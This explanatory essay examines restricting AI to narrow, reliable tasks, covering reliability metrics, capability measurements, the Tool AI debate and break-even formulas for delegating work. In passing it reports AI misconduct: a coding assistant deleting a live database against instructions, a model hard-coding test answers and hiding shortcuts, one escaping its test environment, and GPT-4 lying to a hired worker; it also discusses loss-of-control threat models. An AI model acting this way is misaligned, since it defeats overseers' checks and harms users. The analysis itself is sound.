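# Restricting AI to narrow, reliable tasks as a deployment strategy

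## What a narrow, reliable deployment is

In a narrow, reliable deployment, a company, industry or government allows artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do only a limited set of jobs that they perform dependably, and postpones or rules out using them as broad, autonomous workers. For example, a clinic might use a language model to draft letters summarizing patients' visits, have a doctor sign each letter, and not use the model for prescriptions. The strategy restricts only how the model is used, and as of late 2026 the model can usually do far more than the clinic permits.

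Any plan to restrict AI to narrow tasks needs a task boundary, which is a written statement of the inputs a system may receive, the actions it may take, the conditions under which it may run and the people who may use it. A narrow deployment is the use of an AI system within such a boundary. People also use "narrow" more loosely. Some mean that a system cannot act alone, others that it covers only one subject, and others that it is simply weak. Limiting a system's autonomy, subject range or capability can leave the other two unchanged.

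### Autonomy, generality and ability

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving its steps. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can take on, and ability is how well it does a given task. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shape of proteins, has very high ability at that task, but it has no other use and takes no actions in the world. A robotic lawn mower works without anyone steering it, but it has only one job, which takes little skill. A future self-driving car that drove better than every human would have high autonomy and high ability but lack generality, since it could not draft a contract or break into a bank's computers.

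The car also illustrates two different kinds of danger. There is very little risk of it escaping human control, because it can do nothing except drive. But a fault in how it recognises pedestrians would still kill people. Low generality reduces the first danger but not the second, which depends on reliability.

The essay Keep The Future Human argues against building AI that could replace people, and its chapter *Engineering the future* extends the scheme. The chapter ranks systems with only one of the three properties as the least problematic, and gives a small language model as an example of generality alone. Systems with two have wider uses and higher risks. The essay would forbid systems that have all three to a high degree, and it calls what remains under human control Tool AI. This reasoning rests on what each property makes possible rather than on measured harm, but it shows why a restriction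 need not reduce all three properties at once.

Autonomy is the easiest of them to set by choice. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's ability. (An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal.) Their five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the agent's model and tools fixed. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the work and can take over any part of the rest. A consultant reviews the plan and comments on findings, but the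 agent does the work and the user may have no way to edit it directly.

Conversely, a fairly weak agent can run unattended if its job is simple and well defined. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent that processes sums all day without supervision, with access only to a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency. A task boundary can therefore set how often a person must approve a step, which tools the agent can use, or both.

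### Narrow models and narrow deployments

Generality is harder to define, because it can describe the model or the job. A narrow model lacks abilities outside its task. A spam filter, for example, judges whether a message is junk, and no wording of the message can make it do a different task. A general model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task. An organisation that uses one on a help page and instructs it to answer questions on a single subject has a general model in a narrow deployment. New York City did roughly this with a chatbot that advised business owners.

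A faulty spam filter can only misfile mail. The city's chatbot may look just as specialised to the person typing a question, but it runs on a general model that keeps its other abilities while it does the narrow job. The instructions, permissions and software around the model are what limit it to that job, so the limit is only as reliable as they are.

A narrow job does not make a system dependable either. New York City deployed its chatbot to advise businesses, but the chatbot told them to do things that were illegal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among systems that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. The paper also lists a coding assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Withholding the permission to delete would have prevented the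 Replit failure, but a tighter boundary would not have helped in New York, where the chatbot failed at the task it was deployed to do.

### Accuracy and reliability

Suppose two systems read invoices and enter the totals in a company's accounts, and each gets 90% of them right. The first fails on every handwritten invoice, which make up a tenth of the invoices, and never fails on a printed one. The second fails on one invoice in ten with no pattern, so it may get the same invoice right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday.

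The two systems have the same accuracy, the average share of tasks a system gets right, but they are not equally useful. With the first, the company sends handwritten invoices to a clerk and automates the other 90% without error. With the second, the clerk has to check every invoice or the company has to accept the mistakes, and the chance of getting even ten invoices in a row right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The systems differ in reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system works under varied conditions and how limited the harm is when it fails.

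Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they draw from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill. The first, consistency, is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result. To measure it, they find the share of runs *p* that succeed on each task, then average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. In the invoice example, *p* is either 1 or 0 for every sheet the first system reads, so each term equals 1 and the score is 1. For the second system, *p* is 0.9 for every sheet, so the score is 0.8², or 0.64. A task that fails every time scores as high as one that succeeds every time. This makes sense for a narrow deployment because the company can exclude cases that always fail from the task.

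Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence gives warning of a failure. Calibration, a common test of this, can mislead. If the second system attaches 90% confidence to every invoice, it is perfectly calibrated because it is right 90% of the time, but the clerk cannot tell which invoices to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often successes carry higher confidence than failures. They combine the two in the Brier score, here one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. A first system that reported full confidence on print and none on handwriting would score 1. The second would score 0.91, only slightly lower, even though its confidence does not help the clerk find errors.

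The third dimension, robustness, is how well a system performs when conditions change. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan", or break when a database returns its columns in a new order. The first invoice system has a perfect record on printed invoices, but only in the layouts the company tried. It might be less reliable if a supplier redesigned its invoices.

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a restricted sense, to mean how bad the consequences are when a system fails. They score it as one minus the probability of breaking a constraint times the average severity of the breaches, with severity running from 0.25 for minor breaches to 1 for the worst. An agent that commits a minor breach on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a breach of the worst kind on 1% of tasks, though few companies would consider the two interchangeable.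 Because averaging conceals rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate, hard constraint. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, the survey adds recoverability and governability to the list of things to evaluate.

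Better models do not automatically make a deployment reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy across 15 models. They also point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its own range of conditions, which is the technical basis of the strategy. Narrowing the task removes failures that cluster in a recognisable kind of case, like the handwriting in the invoice example. But if failures occur at random, a smaller set of tasks contains the same proportion of them, and the operator has to find another remedy or leave the job to people.

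### What AI can do in late 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure of this ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours completes about half of the tasks that take an expert twelve hours, however long the agent itself takes.

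Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached roughly that level early in the year. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the estimate, which is wide because METR's tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The previous record, from a model released two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. By September, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was describing still longer work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that an internal system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

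The models' ability is uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out results that METR published in November on longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they did worse on work that needs judgment, and that when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. OpenAI's figures for its own research work show a similar spread. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs a finished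 model (inference).

Researchers dispute how far benchmark results carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's tests with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. An extrapolation for the best models of early September gives tasks of 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies tasks of about twelve minutes. Comparing model with model still leaves a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google. Naam acknowledges objections, including that the index behind the extrapolation may not be the ideal measure and that the internal data may include impossible tasks. Still, a gap of that size matters when choosing what to delegate, because an agent that sometimes finishes a day's work can be unreliable on other tasks that take a quarter of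 an hour.

Uneven performance is a reason to select tasks. Success is about three times as common on training-run checks as on the inference coding, and an organisation can tell the two apart in advance. But peak ability is now high, so a firm that confines AI to small jobs in late 2026 leaves available ability unused. Firms gave up little by doing this when the systems could do little else.

Many users already make a version of that choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of work between human turns was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests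 that the increase came partly from users trusting models to do more of what they could already do. The evidence comes from one company and one product, used mostly by programmers, and the length of a stretch is a rough measure of autonomy. Anthropic also offers other possible causes, including harder assignments and improvements to the product.

### Who sets the limit

A restriction can be one company's rule, an industry norm, or a law or treaty, and the same task boundary means something different at each scale.

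One of the mildest kinds of company rule is Claude Code's default requirement that the user approve each action, which the user can turn off. New users run it with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. A stricter rule would not let users turn the requirement off. In either case, the rule covers only that company's products, its management can change it, and competitors don't have to follow it.

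An industry norm binds only the competitors who accept it. Feng and colleagues propose one possible instrument, an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body attests to how an agent behaves so that other developers know what to expect. Certificates, shared technical standards and professional codes depend on customers, insurers and colleagues insisting on them, so a firm willing to do without those people's approval can ignore them.

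Within a country's borders, law prevents a firm from avoiding a limit by finding a more relaxed customer. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, the same way every time, regardless of what a manufacturer's customers would accept. A treaty can extend a limit to firms in other countries, but it depends on each government to enforce the terms at home.

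The clinic's ban on AI prescriptions could be an internal policy, guidance from a medical association, or a statute, and the wording could be the same in each case. A manager could repeal the internal policy in an afternoon, but only a legislature could repeal the statute.

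## Who proposes the restriction, and the arguments for and against it

Proposals to keep AI from acting alone predate the language models that firms now deploy. The early ones came from people who feared losing control of very capable systems. Later, other researchers argued for similar limits because AI was unreliable in everyday use. Someone who fears losing control would keep these limits even on a system that works well, while someone worried about errors would lift them once errors became rare.

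### The proposals

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea of Tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute expected advanced AI to be an agent and was studying how to give it safe goals. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, replied that advanced AI need not be an agent. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no incentive to deceive the driver.

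Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an agent by one instruction. Both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximize some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options, and a person decides. Karnofsky would remove only the instruction to act, so the restriction wouldn't limit how general or capable a tool could be. He set no date for restoring that instruction, but he expected people to extend a tool's autonomy gradually, for example by letting it collect some kinds of data without review once its proposals had proved sound.

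In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single all-purpose machine. Each service does a bounded job in a bounded time. Translation is the model case, since the job ends once the system has translated the text. A translation system might know more chemistry and psychology than any person, because that knowledge improves translations, without needing long-term plans. In this scheme, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services as people ask for them. Drexler does not propose a ban or a time limit. He treats agents as one kind of product among many and argues that nobody needs an all-purpose one, though he thinks guidelines favouring services could make progress safer.

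In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a ban on AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and ability at the level of top human performance or above. Governments would enforce it partly by capping computing power. Aguirre would still allow systems that only answer questions, narrow systems that outperform people at their one task, and general systems up to about human level. For permitted systems that act on their own, he wants a guarantee that limits what they can do, consisting of a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, which in 2025 was practical only for fairly short programs and simple properties. The ban would last until developers could guarantee that the forbidden systems were secure. In the *Executive summary*, Aguirre reserves the decision to go further for humanity as a whole.

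In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose AI that is general but does not act. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals. People could use it to speed up research or to study how to build stronger systems safely. It could also act as a guardrail on agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Bengio and colleagues urge developers and policymakers to favour this approach over agents, and they give no end date. They also mention reducing the risk from agents by narrowing their knowledge, limiting their permitted actions and limiting how far ahead they can plan.

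The case from everyday errors is more modest. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, object to full autonomy because language models invent facts and misread vague instructions, and because the law has no clear way to assign blame when an agent causes harm. They want people to supply context, correct mistakes and take over when the stakes are high. They express the trade-off as a formula:

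U = V·S − C_h − C_e

Here U is the usefulness of the arrangement, V the value of a completed task, S the success rate, C_h the cost of people's time and C_e the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement is the amount that makes U largest. In an invented example, a completed task is worth $100, and an agent working alone succeeds 80% of the time and causes an average of $30 of damage per task, so U is $50. A reviewer who costs $15 per task raises the success rate to 95% and cuts the damage to $5, which brings U to $75. A better agent might succeed 97% of the time alone and cause $4 of damage, so that U is $93. If the same reviewer raises its success rate only to 99% and cuts the damage to $2, U falls to $82, and the firm does better without the reviewer. Zou and colleagues expect this to happen as AI improves, and they limit their recommendation to the present stage of development.

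Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing with Rabanser in *New Paper*, a post about their reliability study, predict that unreliability will keep holding back deployment even if nobody imposes a restriction, unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they think agents need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for the unpredictability of the remaining failures not to matter, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for that. They acknowledge that a linear projection of recent progress reaches full reliability in three years, but they don't trust it because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

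Even if they are right about the technology, the limit holds only for deployers who notice failures and suffer the consequences. New York City's chatbot and Replit's coding assistant went into use even though they were unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that deployers set reliability thresholds for release, much as aviation requires certification. A firm that did so would be restricting itself on purpose.

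### The argument from loss of control

Aguirre's case for a ban rests on three premises:

1. People could permanently lose control only of a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high ability.
2. Developers can build systems that lack one of the three, and withholding it removes the danger.
3. Waiting keeps most of the benefit of AI and leaves the rest available for later.

It follows that nobody should build a system with all three until its developers can show that it is safe.

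The first premise seems plausible. To escape control and stay out of it, a system would have to act without permission, deal with varied obstacles involving computers, money and people, and outdo the people trying to stop it. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system might try this because almost any goal gives it a reason to gain resources and to stay running, since it can achieve little once someone switches it off. They cite theoretical arguments and case studies, but say the likelihood of a catastrophe is very hard to determine.

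The premise is weaker on how much of each property is too much. Aguirre would permit general systems at human level, but capping one system's ability does not settle what a hundred thousand copies of it could do together. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI that merely imitated human thinking could still surpass people, because it could run as many copies at once that share information quickly.

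People can misuse an AI even if it has no autonomy. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable and obedient tool could take the chemists' place, as Aguirre acknowledges in *Keep The Future Human*. Drexler also lists help for bad actors among the risks of AI services, and Gwern Branwen makes the same point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay mainly about why agents will outcompete tools.

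Aguirre replies that improved versions of current safeguards may be enough, provided that responsible parties manage the systems and decide who gets access. Once a developer releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can remove the safeguards, so he would restrict such releases as governments restrict details of nuclear and explosive technology. This reply doesn't undermine the first premise, because misuse is a different danger from loss of control. But it means that limits on autonomy must be combined with limits on who can use the systems. Restricting a model to one subject may not prevent misuse either, since a model limited to chemistry could still help someone make poison.

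### Whether a tool stays a tool

Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. Readers objected to Karnofsky in 2012 that if a tool differs from an agent by one instruction, anyone who has the tool can write a short program that carries out its advice. Aguirre concedes part of this. He writes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. He suggests two possible approaches, training systems to plan poorly or training them to avoid questions about what to do, but gives no evidence that either would work in a very capable system.

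Defenders of the restriction can answer that the software around a model can set a clear limit, even if the model itself has wider abilities. For example, a clinic can give its letter-writing model no connection to the prescribing system. This limit lasts as long as the clinic controls the software, but it doesn't stop a stranger from downloading the same model and connecting it to something else.

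Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the harmless-sounding step of reporting the result to the user hides most of the difficulty, even if nobody instructs the AI to act on that result. A very able planner would give answers that people could not check. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full reason was a search through billions of possible continuations. If a machine proposed a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, its users would have to trust that it would work.

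The designers might then require answers that users can understand. But a program that meets this requirement has to model the user and choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, which is already a way of acting on the world. In an example Yudkowsky adapts from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports with near certainty that death is close and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which fulfills the prediction and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

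Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally just advises. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking anyone, because getting a person's approval would be more trouble than it was worth. He allowed that a planning program of this sort might be the best design, but insisted that building a safe one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

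To avoid the manipulation problem, Drexler later proposed that developers score advice by what would happen if the user took each option, and give no credit for influencing the user's choice. In the patient's case, the program would compare the patient's health under each treatment and get no credit for causing despair. Drexler warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. Checking has also become easier in some areas. Researchers can now use AlphaFold to check a proposed protein's shape, although they cannot tell from the shape alone whether the protein cures anything.

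MIRI's argument has since shifted from how people specify a program to how they train one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that developers do not write a model's behaviour by hand but reward results, and that training favours initiative more as the tasks get harder. Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, and users complained that it hid such shortcuts in other files. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

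In each of these cases, people had given the model a task to complete. The examples are therefore good evidence that training for task completion produces initiative nobody asked for, but weaker evidence about a system trained only to answer questions. Drexler expects training to have the opposite effect on a bounded service, because if developers reward a translation system for quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for other purposes counts against it.

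Bengio and colleagues accept much of MIRI's diagnosis. They think that both rewarding results and imitating people can give a system goals its developers did not intend, so they would train Scientist AI on an objective that does not depend on anything it causes in the world. Users could also ask it for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that an election forecast could not come true by swaying voters. The researchers expect more computing power to make such a system safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and it gets closer to that solution with more computation. In 2025 this was a research plan, and the case for its safety was theoretical.

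MIRI's objection therefore applies most directly to the narrow deployments that firms run now. When a company confines a current general model to one job, the developer has usually already trained that model to finish tasks with tools, and describing the job narrowly doesn't undo that training.

### Narrow systems joined together

Suppose a retailer separately approves four AI systems, one each for forecasting demand, negotiating with suppliers by email, paying invoices and setting prices. Each stays within its task. Once the retailer connects them so that each system's output triggers the next, together they run a large part of the business without anyone approving a step. The combined system is fairly general and quite autonomous, even though none of its parts is general. If connecting narrow systems can produce all three properties, restricting each system to a narrow task does not guarantee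 that the second premise holds.

Aguirre treats combining components as an advantage. In Keep The Future Human, he recommends building general, capable systems from several components, some AI and some ordinary software, with people able to follow what passes between them. No single component would come close to the forbidden combination. The retailer's arrangement would not meet his conditions if nobody was reading the messages, so his answer depends on oversight rather than on the parts being narrow.

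Drexler gives the fullest reply. He argues that a set of capable systems won't necessarily behave like one agent, because their goals don't automatically add up to a common one. An operator can set them against each other, with one system proposing a plan and a rival criticising it. The operator can also consult one system without the other, which is impossible with a single agent. And a component that produces outputs by a fixed rule cannot bargain with other components or adapt to their purposes.

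He also concedes that developers could combine services into something that behaves like a single all-purpose agent, and that such behaviour might emerge unintentionally, as capable animals evolved from simpler ones. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, but thinks researchers would learn from experience how to handle them.

The point about fixed functions is weaker for today's language models. A model's internal numbers may stay fixed during use, but its reply depends on everything in the conversation, including messages from other models and notes saved from earlier work, so two models can negotiate with each other. An operator who wants Drexler's protection has to create it by limiting what the components can send each other and what they can store. Approval also has to cover the connections between components, because the retailer's four separate approvals would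 not reveal the risk.

### The argument from waiting

The third premise has two parts, the first being that the permitted systems already deliver most of what people want from AI. Aguirre points out that some of the most impressive scientific tools are narrow and small. AlphaFold, for example, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He argues that medical researchers and physicists need powerful instruments more than they need artificial colleagues. But he also mentions self-driving cars, whose job seems narrow but takes broad knowledge of the world to do reliably enough. Drexler's translator shows that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow role, so the example of self-driving cars counts against narrow models more than against narrow deployments.

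Aguirre also argues that if people wait until they can build the forbidden systems safely, almost everyone still receives the benefits later, whereas if they rush and it goes wrong, they may lose everything and have no second attempt. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. They note that people have already applied this principle to research that makes viruses more dangerous and to schemes for altering the climate.

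"Almost everyone" leaves out people who die before the later abundance arrives, such as a patient whose cure comes five years too late. Aguirre acknowledges that slower cures are a real drawback, without estimating how large, but answers that medical advances would be of little use if AI brought on a global war or the collapse of society. That is a reason to accept the delay for the sake of humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help the patient. People who give more weight to those alive today will accept a shorter delay than people who count future generations equally.

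The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Let p₁ be the chance of an irreversible catastrophe if developers go ahead now, p₂ the chance if they wait, V the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy and D the benefit lost through delay. Waiting is better when

(p₁ − p₂) × V > D

Because V covers everyone's future, a small drop in risk can justify a large D. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. That is an estimate of p₁, but the argument depends on the difference between p₁ and p₂. If both are 10%, the left side is zero and the delay has only drawbacks.

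Waiting reduces the risk if researchers use the time to learn how to verify and control stronger systems, but it may not reduce the risk at all if a less careful group goes ahead in the meantime. Karnofsky considered that possibility in 2012, when critics told him that some developers would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that security measures would be needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Such measures go well beyond a developer's own choice to build tools.

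## Choosing the tasks and setting the reliability they need

A company that confines AI to reliable tasks has to decide which tasks qualify and how reliable the AI must be. Both decisions depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A system that gets 95% of cases right might be good enough for sorting invoices but could cause ruinous losses if it paid them.

For each candidate task, the company needs rough estimates of five quantities: the value of a success (V), the loss from an uncaught error (L), the system's success rate on that kind of task (p), and, if somebody checks the results, the cost of one check (c) and the share of errors it catches (d). The company also has to ask whether it could undo an error after finding it.

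### The break-even success rate

A system that runs unattended gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so the average payoff per task is

pV − (1 − p)L

Leaving the task undone pays nothing. Running the system is better when the average is above zero, which happens when p is greater than

p* = L/(V + L)

An accounts department might have two candidate tasks, each worth $10 when the system gets it right. The first is sending each incoming invoice to the right manager. A misdirected invoice costs $50 in late fees and wasted time, so p* is 50/60, or 83%. The second is updating a supplier's bank details. An error, such as accepting a fraudster's account number, costs $10,000, so p* is 10,000/10,010, or 99.9%.

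When L is much larger than V, the tolerable error rate is roughly V/L, so an estimate of L that is ten times too low allows ten times too many errors. L is usually the hardest of the five numbers to estimate, because the worst errors are rare and the company may never have seen one. A company may also leave out losses that fall on other people. The business owners who followed the New York City chatbot's illegal advice bore the legal risk, so counting only the city's own losses would have set the reliability target too low.

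The same formula gives the largest loss per error at which unattended use still breaks even for a known success rate, which is V × p/(1 − p). Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for OpenAI's agents on training-run checks, so the loss from an error can be up to 3.8 times the value of a success. Their success rate on complex inference coding is 25%, which lowers the limit to a third of the value of a success. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated retailer of computer parts, and the best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of them. Newer models may do better, but at that failure rate the loss from an error could be no more than 1.5 times the value of a success.

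### Adding a check

A check that catches a share d of errors saves dL on each wrong result, and it costs c on every result, right or wrong. It pays when

(1 − p)dL > c

This assumes that the company drops a task when the check finds an error, and that the check never rejects correct work. If the check does reject correct work, the company also loses V each time.

Suppose the system sends 95% of invoices to the right manager. Unattended, it earns 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $50, or $7 per invoice. A clerk could check each invoice for $3 and catch 80% of the errors, but that would save only 0.05 × 0.8 × $50, or $2 per invoice. The department should therefore let the system run alone.

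On bank details the system does better, with a success rate of 99%, and yet it loses an average of $90.10 per change. Here a clerk can phone the supplier on the number already in the company's records. If the call costs $5 and catches 95% of errors, it saves $95, so the check is clearly worth making. The department still loses ten cents per change, though:

$9.90 − (0.01 × 0.05 × $10,000) − $5 = −$0.10

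The condition for a check compares checked use with unchecked use, and both can be worse than doing nothing. To beat doing nothing, the checked system needs a success rate above

((1 − d)L + c)/(V + (1 − d)L)

which is 99.02% in this case. If the phone call caught 99% of errors instead of 95%, the requirement would fall to 95.5% and the department would earn $3.90 per change. Improving the check from 95% to 99% relaxes the demand on the AI a great deal, and it may be much easier than improving the AI.

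In practice, without the system, a clerk would update the bank details. If the clerk costs $5 per change and gets 99.99% right, the department earns about $4.00 per change, ten cents more than with the system and the better phone call. More generally, if a person succeeds at rate h and costs w per task, an unattended system has to succeed at a rate above h − w/(V + L) to do better than the person, ignoring the system's running costs. When L is large, w/(V + L) is close to zero, so the system has to be nearly as reliable as the person it replaces.

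### Errors that nobody can undo

All these formulas use averages, and an average is a poor guide when one error could bankrupt the company or kill someone. An activity that earns a little on most days but bankrupts the company once in ten years can have a positive average until the bankruptcy. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint. A company choosing tasks can do the same by first ruling out every task in which a single uncaught error could do severe and permanent harm, then applying the formulas to the rest.

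For the remaining tasks, L depends partly on whether an error can be reversed. The department can redirect an invoice at any time before payment is due, but it can't recall money from a fraudster's account. It could lower L by holding every change of bank details for two days before it takes effect. This works only if someone, perhaps the supplier, gets a notice and has a reason to read it, because a reversible error costs as much as a permanent one if the company never notices it.

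### Tasks with a cheap, independent check

A check is independent if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the system. The phone call is independent because it relies on the old records. A second copy of the same model reading the same forged letter would probably accept it too, even if it was good at catching mistyped digits. The company therefore has to estimate d from the errors its system actually makes. Human checkers may also fail to keep catching those errors month after month.

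Models tend to succeed more often at tasks that are easy to check. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, and Newsroom America notes that this has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Easily checked tasks are therefore better candidates, because p is higher and c is lower. But a model can also learn to satisfy a check without doing the work, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on coding tests, so a company should keep at least some of its checks out of the agent's reach.

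Work that depends on judgment is a weaker candidate. Using a second model to check it doesn't solve the problem, since METR found that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, models are improving at this kind of work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, a task on which every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier.

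General rankings don't help much in estimating p for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard it sets for its employees. A company needs results from its own invoices, with its suppliers' odd layouts.

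### Errors over many steps

Many tasks consist of a chain of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

To succeed 99% of the time over 100 steps, an agent needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, on each step. The break-even rate p* therefore limits how many steps a task can have. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task with the same p* as the invoices (83%) can have up to 18 steps, while one with the same p* as the bank details (99.9%) can't have even one.

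A large batch of work can be many short tasks rather than one long chain. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, a mistake on one of a thousand invoices doesn't affect the others, so the department can apply the break-even formula to each invoice separately.

Companies already keep their chains short. In a survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, 68% of agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Checking the work every ten steps can make success much more likely. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. A check after each block of ten steps catches 90% of faulty blocks, which the agent then repeats. About 99% of the blocks that pass are correct,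 and the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without checks. The agent takes about 109 steps on average, so most of the extra work is in the checks.

### Where the step formula goes wrong

The calculation assumes that each repeat of a block has an independent chance of success, but a model often fails the same task every time, in which case repeating it only adds to the bill. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which every run had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

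Correlated errors can also make long chains more reliable than the formula implies. For example, an agent that gets every step wrong in 1% of its hundred-step tasks and every step right in the rest averages 99% accuracy per step. It completes 99% of the tasks, while the formula predicts 37%.

On the other hand, correlated errors cause losses all at once. If a supplier changes its letterhead, the system may misread every invoice from that supplier on the same morning. The average loss per invoice might be the same as with scattered errors, but a department that can correct five mistakes a day may not be able to correct five hundred.

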